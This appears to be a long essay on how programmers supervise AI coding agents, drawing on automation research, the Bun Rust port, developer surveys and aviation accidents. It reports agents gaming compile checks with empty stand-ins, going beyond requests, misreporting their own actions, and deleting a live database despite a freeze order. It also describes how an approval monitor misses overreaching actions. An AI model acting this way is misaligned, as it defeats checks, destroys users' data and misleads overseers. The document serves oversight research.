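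The meta-analysis relied heavily on students doing laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning noted that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They found little sign of the trade-off in these four, but only one had measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

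*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as the degree of automation rose, and the researchers did not observe the expected harm to performance when something failed. They warned designers against applying results from simple work to complex work.

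Wickens and colleagues objected that the simulated failure was in the plant rather than in the automation. The automation helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve failed to close. A better assistant may well help people deal with a faulty valve, but the study did not test what they do when the assistant recommends a wrong step. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. Its awareness test covered which readings were important, but a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for complex work.

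Programmers resemble the nuclear crews more than the students, because they have years of training and work on a complicated system that they already partly understand. The simulator is also a fair model of an outage in which a working agent helps a programmer find a fault, and its results are encouraging for that use. But an agent that has written the wrong code has itself failed, as the assistant did in the laboratory experiments. A team planning for its agents' mistakes should therefore assume some lumberjack effect, without relying on any particular size.

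### When there is too much code to read

A person can be involved in every choice only if there are few enough choices. Bainbridge called it impossible for a person to check a machine in real time when it makes decisions faster and better than they do. Coding agents can make the task impossible just by writing more code than a programmer can check, even if the programmer is the better judge of each line.

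*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Over 11 days in May 2026, its creator, Sumner, supervised up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at a time while they translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a good result.

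Suppose a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day. Reading the original Zig code would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 days. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 315 days. Even someone who read four times as fast would need 79. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take the first reader more than three hours to read.

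Sumner relied mainly on checks that machines could run. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old program and the new one. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the code only after every test passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped, and he confirmed for himself that the tests were running. The Rust compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in the Zig version. At one point it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list. At least two other agents reviewed the code that each agent wrote. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to find ways it was wrong.

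He worked mostly on the process himself. He spent about three hours deciding how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, reviewed the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then monitored the agents' output, and when something went wrong he usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours. He also read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

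This is a partial answer to Bainbridge. Sumner could not check each decision, so he checked whether the checks worked, and sampled the rest.

He also treated merging the code and releasing it as separate decisions. The merge was on 14 May. Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding an unreleased Bun version number in his own installation. The first stable public release, which Willison also wrote about, was out by 26 August.

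By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version had removed. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list of changed files sat inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the released version, so the feature worked for developers who were debugging and broke for users. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

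Nineteen faults in a million lines is a good result, although the count includes only those that somebody noticed. Tests of behaviour also don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. A commenter in a forum thread titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argued that a traditional rewrite would by now have produced code in the normal style of Rust, so the team still has that work to do. Sumner accepts that the code still needs restructuring, and planned to do it gradually after the release.

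In the Bun port, the old program already defined almost exactly what the new one should do, an advantage that most projects lack. A team adding a way for customers to cancel orders, for example, has no old version to compare with and has to write its tests from the same incomplete understanding that produced the request. The port is good evidence that a team can manage without reading all the code when the correct behaviour is already defined, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for new features.

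### What each choice costs

Writing code by hand is the slowest choice. Sumner estimated that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, while the agents' work cost around $165,000 at list prices. Few teams will therefore write a whole product by hand, but they can write selected modules themselves. The best candidates are modules that a programmer may have to repair in a hurry and those in which a wrong result would look right to most people. Writing them also keeps the programmer in practice.

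Programmers have less work to do if they keep only the design. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues wrote the pseudocode, an informal outline of the program's steps, and had the model fill it in. The developer then knew how the codebase was organised and could see whether the agent had built anything extra. The programmer still chooses the action but no longer carries it out, so the advice from the 2014 meta-analysis suggests that some of the benefit is lost.

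A team that can change a module only through an agent also depends on that agent being available. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the model used to port Bun from Zig to Rust was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, because the translation follows the original closely. Programmers have no familiar earlier version to help them understand code that an agent designed from scratch.

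Alternatively, the programmer can write the code while the AI searches the codebase, explains unfamiliar parts, and looks for mistakes in the programmer's work. The automation then stops before choosing the action, which is the point where the meta-analysis found its drawbacks increasing. The AI's errors also do less harm, because a false warning wastes a few minutes and a missed mistake usually leaves the code no worse than it was. However, the team gives up most of the agent's speed. This arrangement suits short changes with serious consequences, such as changes to the rules for who may see a patient's records, since writing 40 lines by hand takes little time.

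Tests, types and staged release can keep up with an agent's output, but human readers can't. Types label the kind of value each part of a program handles, and the compiler uses them to rule out whole classes of error without anyone having to think of an example. Unlike types, tests can check whether the program does what the customer wanted, but only for the cases somebody wrote down. Releasing to a few users first can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but only by exposing those users to them.

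These checks take work to build and maintain, and an agent that writes its own tests can weaken them. A person should therefore write the tests that define success, or at least read them closely, and the team should prevent the agent from changing them. Even strict checks have exceptions. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give its usual guarantees about memory.

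A second model can review code quickly and fairly cheaply, but its value depends on whether it misses the same defects as the first reviewer. Suppose a large change contains 100 defects and each reviewer misses 20. About four defects get past both if their misses are unrelated, but if they miss the same 20, the second review adds nothing. For any pair of models, the number that gets past both is probably between four and 20.

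Developers have tried to reduce this overlap. Some in the Reddit threads use models from different companies, expecting each to miss different things. Another runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, after finding that reviewing everything at once tends to produce generic advice. Nobody in these threads measured how many errors the models shared.

In the Bun port, separate sessions of Claude reviewed the code that Claude had written. The separation kept the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewers, but it could not give them knowledge that the model lacked. They caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. The bugs they missed could have come from a shared blind spot, since a model that misreads a familiar-looking line when writing it may misread it again when reviewing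 it. Human reviewers might also have missed those bugs, so this evidence is only suggestive. A team can measure how much its own reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting known defects in a change and counting those that every reviewer misses.

### Choosing by cost of failure and ease of reversal

Park and colleagues note that practitioners now argue about whether humans need to review every change an agent makes or only the risky ones. Risk here includes how much harm a failure would do and how easily the team could undo it. Bainbridge's point about shutdown also applies, since a system that can easily stop or go back needs less from its supervisor. The table below combines harm and ease of reversal with the costs above. It is a judgement that no experiment has tested.

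| If it fails | Undoing it | Example | Who does the work | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Easy | A report for use inside the company | The agent designs and writes it. | Tests and types. A person tries the result and reads little of the code. |
| Little harm | Hard | The format in which a public service returns data, which other companies will build on | A person designs the format, and the agent writes the code behind it. | Tests. A person reads everything that outsiders will depend on. |
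| Serious harm | Easy | A shop's checkout page, with the old version ready to restore | A person chooses the approach, and the agent writes most of the code. | Tests that a person has approved, a different model as reviewer, and staged release. A person reads the parts that handle money. |
| Serious harm | Hard | Permanently deleting customer records | A person designs it and writes the critical part, with AI as adviser. | A second person reads all of it, and the team rehearses on a copy of the data. |

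The rows apply to pieces of work, and one request may contain several pieces. If a team asks for a new account page and the conversion of all the old customer records in one request, it should separate the conversion from the page. Otherwise it will review the page too heavily or the conversion too lightly.

A failure is also harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. A programmer can correct a wrong tax calculation in a minute, but if it has been running for three months, the company has thousands of invoices to reissue. A change whose failure would be silent therefore belongs in one of the rows marked "hard", even if restoring the old code takes one command.

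The Bun port was closest to the third row. A bad release would have affected many users, but the old version was still available, and early testers could report problems before everyone else had to rely on the new one.

A team also needs enough reading time for the rows it chooses. The practitioner mentioned earlier, whose output had grown to between 10,000 and 20,000 lines a week, would need 25 to 50 hours to read it all at 400 lines an hour. If that person has ten hours a week for careful reading, they can cover about 4,000 lines. The team then has to decide which lines to read, and either find automatic checks it trusts for the rest or have its agents write less.

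## Watching an agent and approving what it does

After starting an agent, a programmer can watch it, answer its requests for permission, or do something else until there is a finished change to read. In every case, the programmer has to notice when something is wrong. Researchers call it complacency when people check a machine less than its failures warrant because it has been reliable. But checking less is not always complacent, since nobody loses anything when a programmer stops reading, for example, an agent's requests to list the files in a folder.

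### Why attention falls

NASA's scheme for classifying aircraft incidents included complacency as early as 1976, but for years nobody measured its effect on performance. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first evidence of that effect, from two experiments with 40 people. The main task was a simple flight simulation with three simultaneous jobs, run over four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched the gauges for faults.

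*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. The computer usually detected and corrected this. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The computer's reliability was constant for some participants, at either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults caught in every ten-minute block, and alternated between those two levels for the others. All the participants knew that the computer would miss some faults and that they had to catch those themselves.

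The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people with the unchanging computer caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed. The group with the changing computer was catching more than 80% of these faults after the fourth block, while the other group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers then switched the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes. The group with the unchanging computer improved but still did not detect faults as well as the other group.

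The computer's average reliability made no difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in ten minutes were no more alert than people whose computer missed two. Bainbridge's point that people stop paying attention when little happens can't fully explain this, since the first group had a fault to catch about every minute and a half.

Competition for attention explains the result better. When the participants in the 1993 study had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was steady. They missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel continuously by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey drew the same conclusion in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. A team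 should therefore not expect its senior programmers to be immune.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to programming. A programmer reading a change has far longer than ten seconds, and the code stays still. But a wrong line of code may look normal, whereas a pointer in the wrong place is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. The conditions that produced complacency also occur in programming. A programmer who runs three agents while writing a design document has to divide their attention among several jobs, and has little reason to check on an agent that has done well all week.

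### How programmers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews represent well-equipped early users better than programmers in general.

The developers described four forms of oversight. The first, which the researchers call a priori control, is setting limits before handing over a task, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. The second is co-planning, in which the developer works out an approach with the agent and breaks the job into small pieces. The developer may then monitor the agent in real time. Last, the developer reviews the result, which the researchers call post hoc review.

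Few developers monitored the agent much in real time. Most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered when corrected halfway, so it was better to stop it, improve the prompt and start again.

The researchers suspect that these developers monitored so little because they handed out small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. This is a reasonable way to work, because the developer can give checking full attention once the agent has stopped. But it depends on tasks staying small, and some runs are getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25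 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Because developers monitored the agent so little, they had to catch most errors in review. Review was tiring because they felt they had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed something, in case it had also changed another part. A 500-line change that needs two rounds of fixes can mean reading 1,500 lines. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to get through this work.

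Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of its work. One read the plan carefully but ignored the steps between the plan and the result. Relying on the plan fails whenever an agent departs from it, which is common enough that 51% of respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* gave changes beyond the request as a reason for stepping in. Comparing the list of changed files with the plan takes a minute and catches the more obvious departures.

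Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let the agent regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. This position is consistent, but it requires tests that capture everything the customer wants. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed the defects that the automatic checks let through.

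Developers also skimmed by looking over function names, reading the agent's summary, or asking it to diagram how data moved through a large change. Skimming can show that a whole component is missing or unnecessary, but it won't reveal a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal to". Another weakness of summaries and diagrams is that they come from the agent whose work the developer is checking.

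The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, so people relied on it most where they were least able to judge its work. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier had released a feature written in it, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though both may make the same mistake.

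The researchers at first disagreed about whether these shortcuts were risky or ways of coping. They eventually agreed to call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that using agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. Passi is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. The interviews also took place only once and did not compare how people checked agents' work with how they reviewed colleagues' code, so they can't show that anyone's checking got worse.

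### Approving actions

The finished code does not show everything an agent has done. An agent may run a command that deletes data, or open a file containing a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Claude Code therefore asks permission by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, and other agents have similar prompts. The programmer has to judge what the action will do, often in the middle of other work.

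*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. How carefully they reviewed an agent's code was a poor guide to how carefully they approved its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

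The respondents did take some account of risk. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share who often approved without close review was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or to outside services (36%).

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more casually. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. A talk about security incidents would probably do little to fix the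 problem.

The survey shows that many developers, by their own account, don't look closely at requests, but the researchers did not measure whether anything harmful got through. Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely is sensible. The researchers also did not ask about allowlists, settings that approve certain actions in advance.

Anthropic's records of Claude Code use, which don't rely on people's memory, show that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

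This is plausible, and 57% of the survey's respondents said they watch the output and intervene when needed. But interruptions could also become more common even if people watched no more closely than before, because users who have turned off permission prompts can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who give up early.

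Interruptions are a rough measure of how often people catch errors, because people also interrupt for other reasons. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the person already had enough help to continue alone. Even a count of corrections would leave out the errors that people missed.

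Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and it describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful person will also approve 93. Telling careful from careless approval requires knowing how many of the harmful requests people refuse, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

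At this acceptance rate, someone who gets 60 requests in a day refuses about four. Approving becomes a habit, which the person has to break each time they refuse.

### Keeping people attentive

The laboratory results suggest a simple first step: setting aside time for checking. Participants who had nothing else to do caught the computer's failures efficiently, so a programmer who stops other work to review a change should catch more errors than one who reads it between messages. The team could set two review periods a day and limit how many agents each person runs at once. Agents would sometimes have to wait, so the team would lose some of their speed. The delay matters less for finished changes than for permission requests, which hold up the agent until somebody answers.

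#### Fewer requests, and automatic screening

The obvious remedy for permission requests is to have fewer of them. An agent that needs to run six tests can ask once for permission to run any test in the project, so the person makes one larger decision instead of six trivial ones. But a dangerous action can go unnoticed in a request that also covers 19 harmless ones. It is safer to group only actions that carry the same low risk and to keep each deletion or release as a separate request.

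A preview of what will change also makes a request easier to judge. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (side-by-side displays of old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, perhaps because careful developers tend to both inspect diffs and review requests closely. The researchers propose testing previews.

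Teams should also agree on these permissions. In the survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom an agent got, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only about 2%. Without a common rule, the most relaxed member of the team could let an agent change the payment system without approval.

Software can take over many of the remaining approvals. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without approval. A separate AI model decides whether the user has authorised any riskier action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't get an unauthorised action approved. A fast check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever was blocked. After three refusals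 in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts a person to decide.

In Anthropic's test, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is about nine misses, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Being asked to clean up a pull request, for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

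Whether a 17% miss rate is an improvement depends on how carefully a person would have checked the same actions. Auto mode helps someone who has switched off all the prompts, because it catches most of the actions that should be stopped and would otherwise have run unchecked. Anthropic accepts that it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully, and does not recommend it as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Most teams would need to compare auto mode with tired people reviewing the same 52 actions, but nobody has published a miss rate for them.

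People can also become complacent about automated screening. If they see it block the right actions week after week, they will have little reason to wonder what it lets through. For actions that must never happen, such as deleting the customer database, it is therefore better to withhold the necessary access from the agent, so that preventing them doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

#### Forming a view first, returning to manual work, and rotation

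Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, people's tendency to agree with an AI system's answer when they see it before forming their own. A reviewer can guard against this by spending two minutes on the task description before opening the change, writing down which files they expect it to touch, how they would do the task, and which case is most likely to go wrong. For a task about cancelling orders, the note might read, "Order and refund code. Must handle a parcel that has already left."

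If the change also touches the login code, the reviewer has a reason to ask why. If it contains nothing about parcels already on their way, the omission stands out, whereas someone who reads only the agent's code has to notice it without a prompt. No experiment has tested this with coding agents, but it takes little effort. It works badly when the reviewer knows too little to have a view, though finding that out is useful too, because the developers in the interviews relied on trust in those cases.

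Short returns to manual work have better experimental support. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a similar flight simulation. Participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the gauges for ten minutes, and after handing them back they detected significantly more failures than before.

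In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether switching back and forth could itself harm performance. People alternated between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes of automation, four times over, and showed no lasting decline in performance when they returned to manual control. Each group had only six people, so a small decline could have gone undetected.

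Ten minutes suits watching gauges, but a programmer may need that long to find the right file. A closer equivalent would be for the programmer to do one part of the agent's task by hand in each working session, ideally the part whose failures they have to detect. Someone who reviews an agent's bug fixes could trace one of the day's bugs to its cause before reading the agent's explanation. This is meant to keep the programmer's attention on the agent's work. A team can find out whether it also preserves programming skill only by testing people without the agent.

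Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating the people who oversee agents. A new reviewer hasn't spent three weeks watching this agent succeed, so they may check its work more carefully. But they would need time to build the current picture of the work that Bainbridge called working storage. A reasonable compromise is to keep one programmer responsible for each part of the codebase, so that someone always knows it well, and have somebody else review every fifth change there. No trial has tested rotation in this setting, and it won't help if everybody on the team trusts the agent equally.

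### Finding out whether checking still works

Most teams already know what share of pull requests they merge and what share of merged changes they later revert, or undo. If a team starts using agents and merges twice as many changes, steady merge and revert rates don't necessarily show that its review is as good as before.

A flat revert rate is hard to reconcile with a sudden surge in failures that users noticed and the team fixed by reverting the changes. But if the number of changes doubles and the rate stays the same, the number of reverts also doubles, so someone who has to deal with each one is worse off. The rate also leaves out defects that nobody has found and those that the team repaired with a further change instead of a revert.

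The rate at which defects get past review can even stay flat while reviewers get much worse at catching them. Suppose that 10% of changes contained a serious defect before the team adopted agents, and that reviewers missed 30% of those. Defects then got past review in 3% of changes. Now suppose the agents write better code, so that only 6% of changes have a serious defect, but reviewers miss half of them. The result is still 3%. Users would notice no difference, and the team would not find out how much it had come to depend on the agents until the quality of their code dropped. If the share of changes with a serious defect went back to 10%, defects would get past review in 5% of changes.

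A merge rate is even less informative, because reviewers usually send a faulty change back for repair and eventually merge it. To measure the quality of the checking separately from the quality of the code, the team needs some changes with faults it already knows about.

#### Planting defects

Planting known defects can test human reviewers as well as AI ones. The best source of defects is the team's own history, since a defect that caused an outage last year is realistic. A colleague who isn't reviewing puts a similar defect into a copy of an agent's change. The copy goes through the normal review queue, but from a branch that the system will not merge, so a missed defect can't reach users. An objection counts as a catch only if it identifies the planted defect. The team should also count false alarms, since a reviewer could catch every planted defect by objecting to everything.

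The same method can test approvals. In an isolated environment with fake credentials, the agent could request access to a password file it doesn't need for its task. A programmer who does well on the code test would still need this one, because careful code reviewers in the survey were about as likely as others to approve actions without close review.

Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if its failures were artificially increased to keep them alert. Her warning applies most strongly when people can't tell planted failures from real ones. A reviewer who finds five planted errors and thinks the agent made them will underrate the agent. The team can avoid most of this by revealing all the planted errors, including those the reviewer missed, as soon as the review is finished.

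It should also plant defects mainly to measure attention, and not expect them to improve it. In the 1992 experiment, when the computer's failure rate was constant, people were no more alert at a high rate than at a low one. They were more alert when the rate alternated between high and low, so planting defects on an irregular schedule may help more than on a regular one. Nobody seems to have tried this with code.

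#### How much a small test can show

Suppose a team plants 20 defects and its reviewers catch 14, or 70%. With so few defects, luck can change the result a lot. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For 14 out of 20, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a range from about 48% to 85%. The reviewers might be missing anywhere from about one defect in seven to slightly more than half.

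Six months later the team repeats the test and catches 10 out of 20 defects, or 50%, down from 70%. The plausible range for the change runs from a fall of about 45 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so the team can't conclude that its checking has declined. The next table shows how the range narrows if the team plants more defects and still catches 70%.

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
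| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

Detecting a decline takes more planted defects than measuring a single rate. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the team would need about 93 defects in each of the two tests. For a fall from 70% to 60%, it would need about 356 in each. A team that plants eight a month would need about a year for each 93-defect test. These calculations also assume that every defect is equally hard to catch and that misses are independent. But a tired reviewer may miss several in one afternoon, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

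A small test can still show that checking is poor. If reviewers catch only 6 of 20 defects, the range for their true catch rate is about 15% to 52%, so they almost certainly miss close to half or more, and the team can act on that without a second test. If most of the missed defects were in tests that the agent had written, the team also knows to read those tests more carefully, whatever the exact catch rate.

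Larger organisations can combine results from several teams, provided the teams plant defects of similar difficulty. A single team can learn more from a small number of planted defects by testing a specific remedy. For example, it could randomly assign half of the planted changes to be reviewed in a quiet period and half between other tasks, then compare how many defects reviewers catch in each group. Twenty changes in each group would again detect only a large difference, but the team could keep adding changes until it had enough to detect a smaller one.

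Secretly inserting errors into people's work and recording whether they notice is also a form of surveillance, and better statistics won't change that. Programmers who suspect that their manager will use the scores against them may reject every change that looks slightly unusual, or spend their time looking for the inserted errors. Logs of agents' actions raise the same worry, since they may also record how many seconds a person took to approve each action. Only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did, so many teams have yet to decide who may see such records.

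Announcing the programme in advance, without the dates, deals with the secrecy, but a manager could still use the results to rank people. The programmers are right to object to that, because each reviewer sees too few defects for a fair ranking. If five reviewers share 20 planted defects, each gets four. A reviewer who catches two has a measured rate of 50%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%, so they could be the best reviewer on the team or the worst. The person running the test should keep only the team's total and delete the names.

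## Taking over when an agent fails

A reviewer who catches a fault in a finished change can usually send it back to the agent. When that no longer works, or when the faulty code is already running and doing damage, the programmer has to take over and diagnose and repair the problem by hand. Even a programmer who still codes regularly may never have read the code closely and may not know what the agent has done in the past hour.

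Unfamiliar code slows down even trivial repairs. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that changing something as small as a font size in agent-written code took quite a while, because the developer first had to work out how the code was put together. Another compared reviewing such code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

The agent may also have changed things outside the code. Suppose an agent has spent 40 minutes moving a shop's customer addresses from one database table to another and then gets stuck. Half the addresses may be in the new table while the shop still saves new ones to the old table, and the agent may have switched off a check to get past an error. The programmer can ask the agent what it did, but one developer in the same interviews estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when they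 were wrong.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been supervising an automated system are less able to take over by hand when it fails, because they haven't been acting on the system and seeing what each action does. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Slides from SA Technologies describe it as trouble keeping track of the state of both the automation and the system. For a programmer, that means trouble keeping track of what the agent has been trying to do and what the code and data look like now.

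Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then having it fail. They measured participants' situation awareness, meaning how well they understood what was going on, and how long they took to decide after the failure. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had over the task while the automation worked. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

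They also listed loss of skill as a possible cause of the problem in general. But a laboratory experiment is too short for a long-held skill to fade, so the delay they measured probably came from participants' poor picture of the situation (Bainbridge called this picture "working storage"). If so, keeping programmers in practice won't remove the delay at takeover. Working in a large codebase is much more complex than a navigation task, so programmers have more to find out and the delay is probably longer.

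*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored sharing work between person and machine in a control task. Sharing the work probably solves only part of the problem of taking over, because a programmer who has chosen the agent's design still doesn't know which command the agent ran five minutes ago.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Writers on automation often cite the crash as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. The July 2012 final report by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, describes several problems besides the pilots' skill.

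The plane was cruising at about 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed. At ten past two in the morning, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against flying too slowly or too fast. The co-pilots had to take over and fly by hand, in some turbulence, without reliable speed readings.

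The disconnection surprised the co-pilots. The cockpit display listed its consequences, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. Eleven seconds later, one co-pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Meanwhile the co-pilot flying had pulled the nose up, so the plane was climbing and losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The warning sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it.

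The crew had less than a minute before the plane left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the plane was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. The original fault lasted only about a minute on any of the speed displays, but by then the danger came from the co-pilot's reaction to it.

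The stall warning was misleading. The computers treated their measurement of the wing's angle as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning then stopped. It therefore went quiet while the plane was deep in the stall and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up again, which silenced it. The guidance bars on his display, which kept disappearing and reappearing, may also have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate.

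Training is harder to classify as a cause. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the airspeed procedure at high altitude, so they could not have lost those skills through disuse. But the BEA also criticised training practices for limiting pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills, and an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled the aircraft poorly. Skill decay may therefore have contributed, but the report does not establish how much. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to react to stall warnings as expected, which makes it less likely that these two pilots were unusually bad.

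The BEA's broadest criticism was that the plan for such failures assumed the crew would first control the plane, then quickly diagnose the fault, and then find the right procedure. When the crew lost control of the flight path, they could no longer make sense of the situation, so they never reached the procedure. A software team makes a similar assumption if its outage plan starts with finding the cause.

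### Software failures and the question of skill

The BEA had 1,300 recorded measurements and two hours of cockpit sound. Evidence about software failures comes mostly from company statements and press reports, which give much less detail about what people knew and did.

#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. SaaStr reports that after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the live production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the platform could not enforce a freeze, and development and production used the same database, so only his instructions protected the live data.

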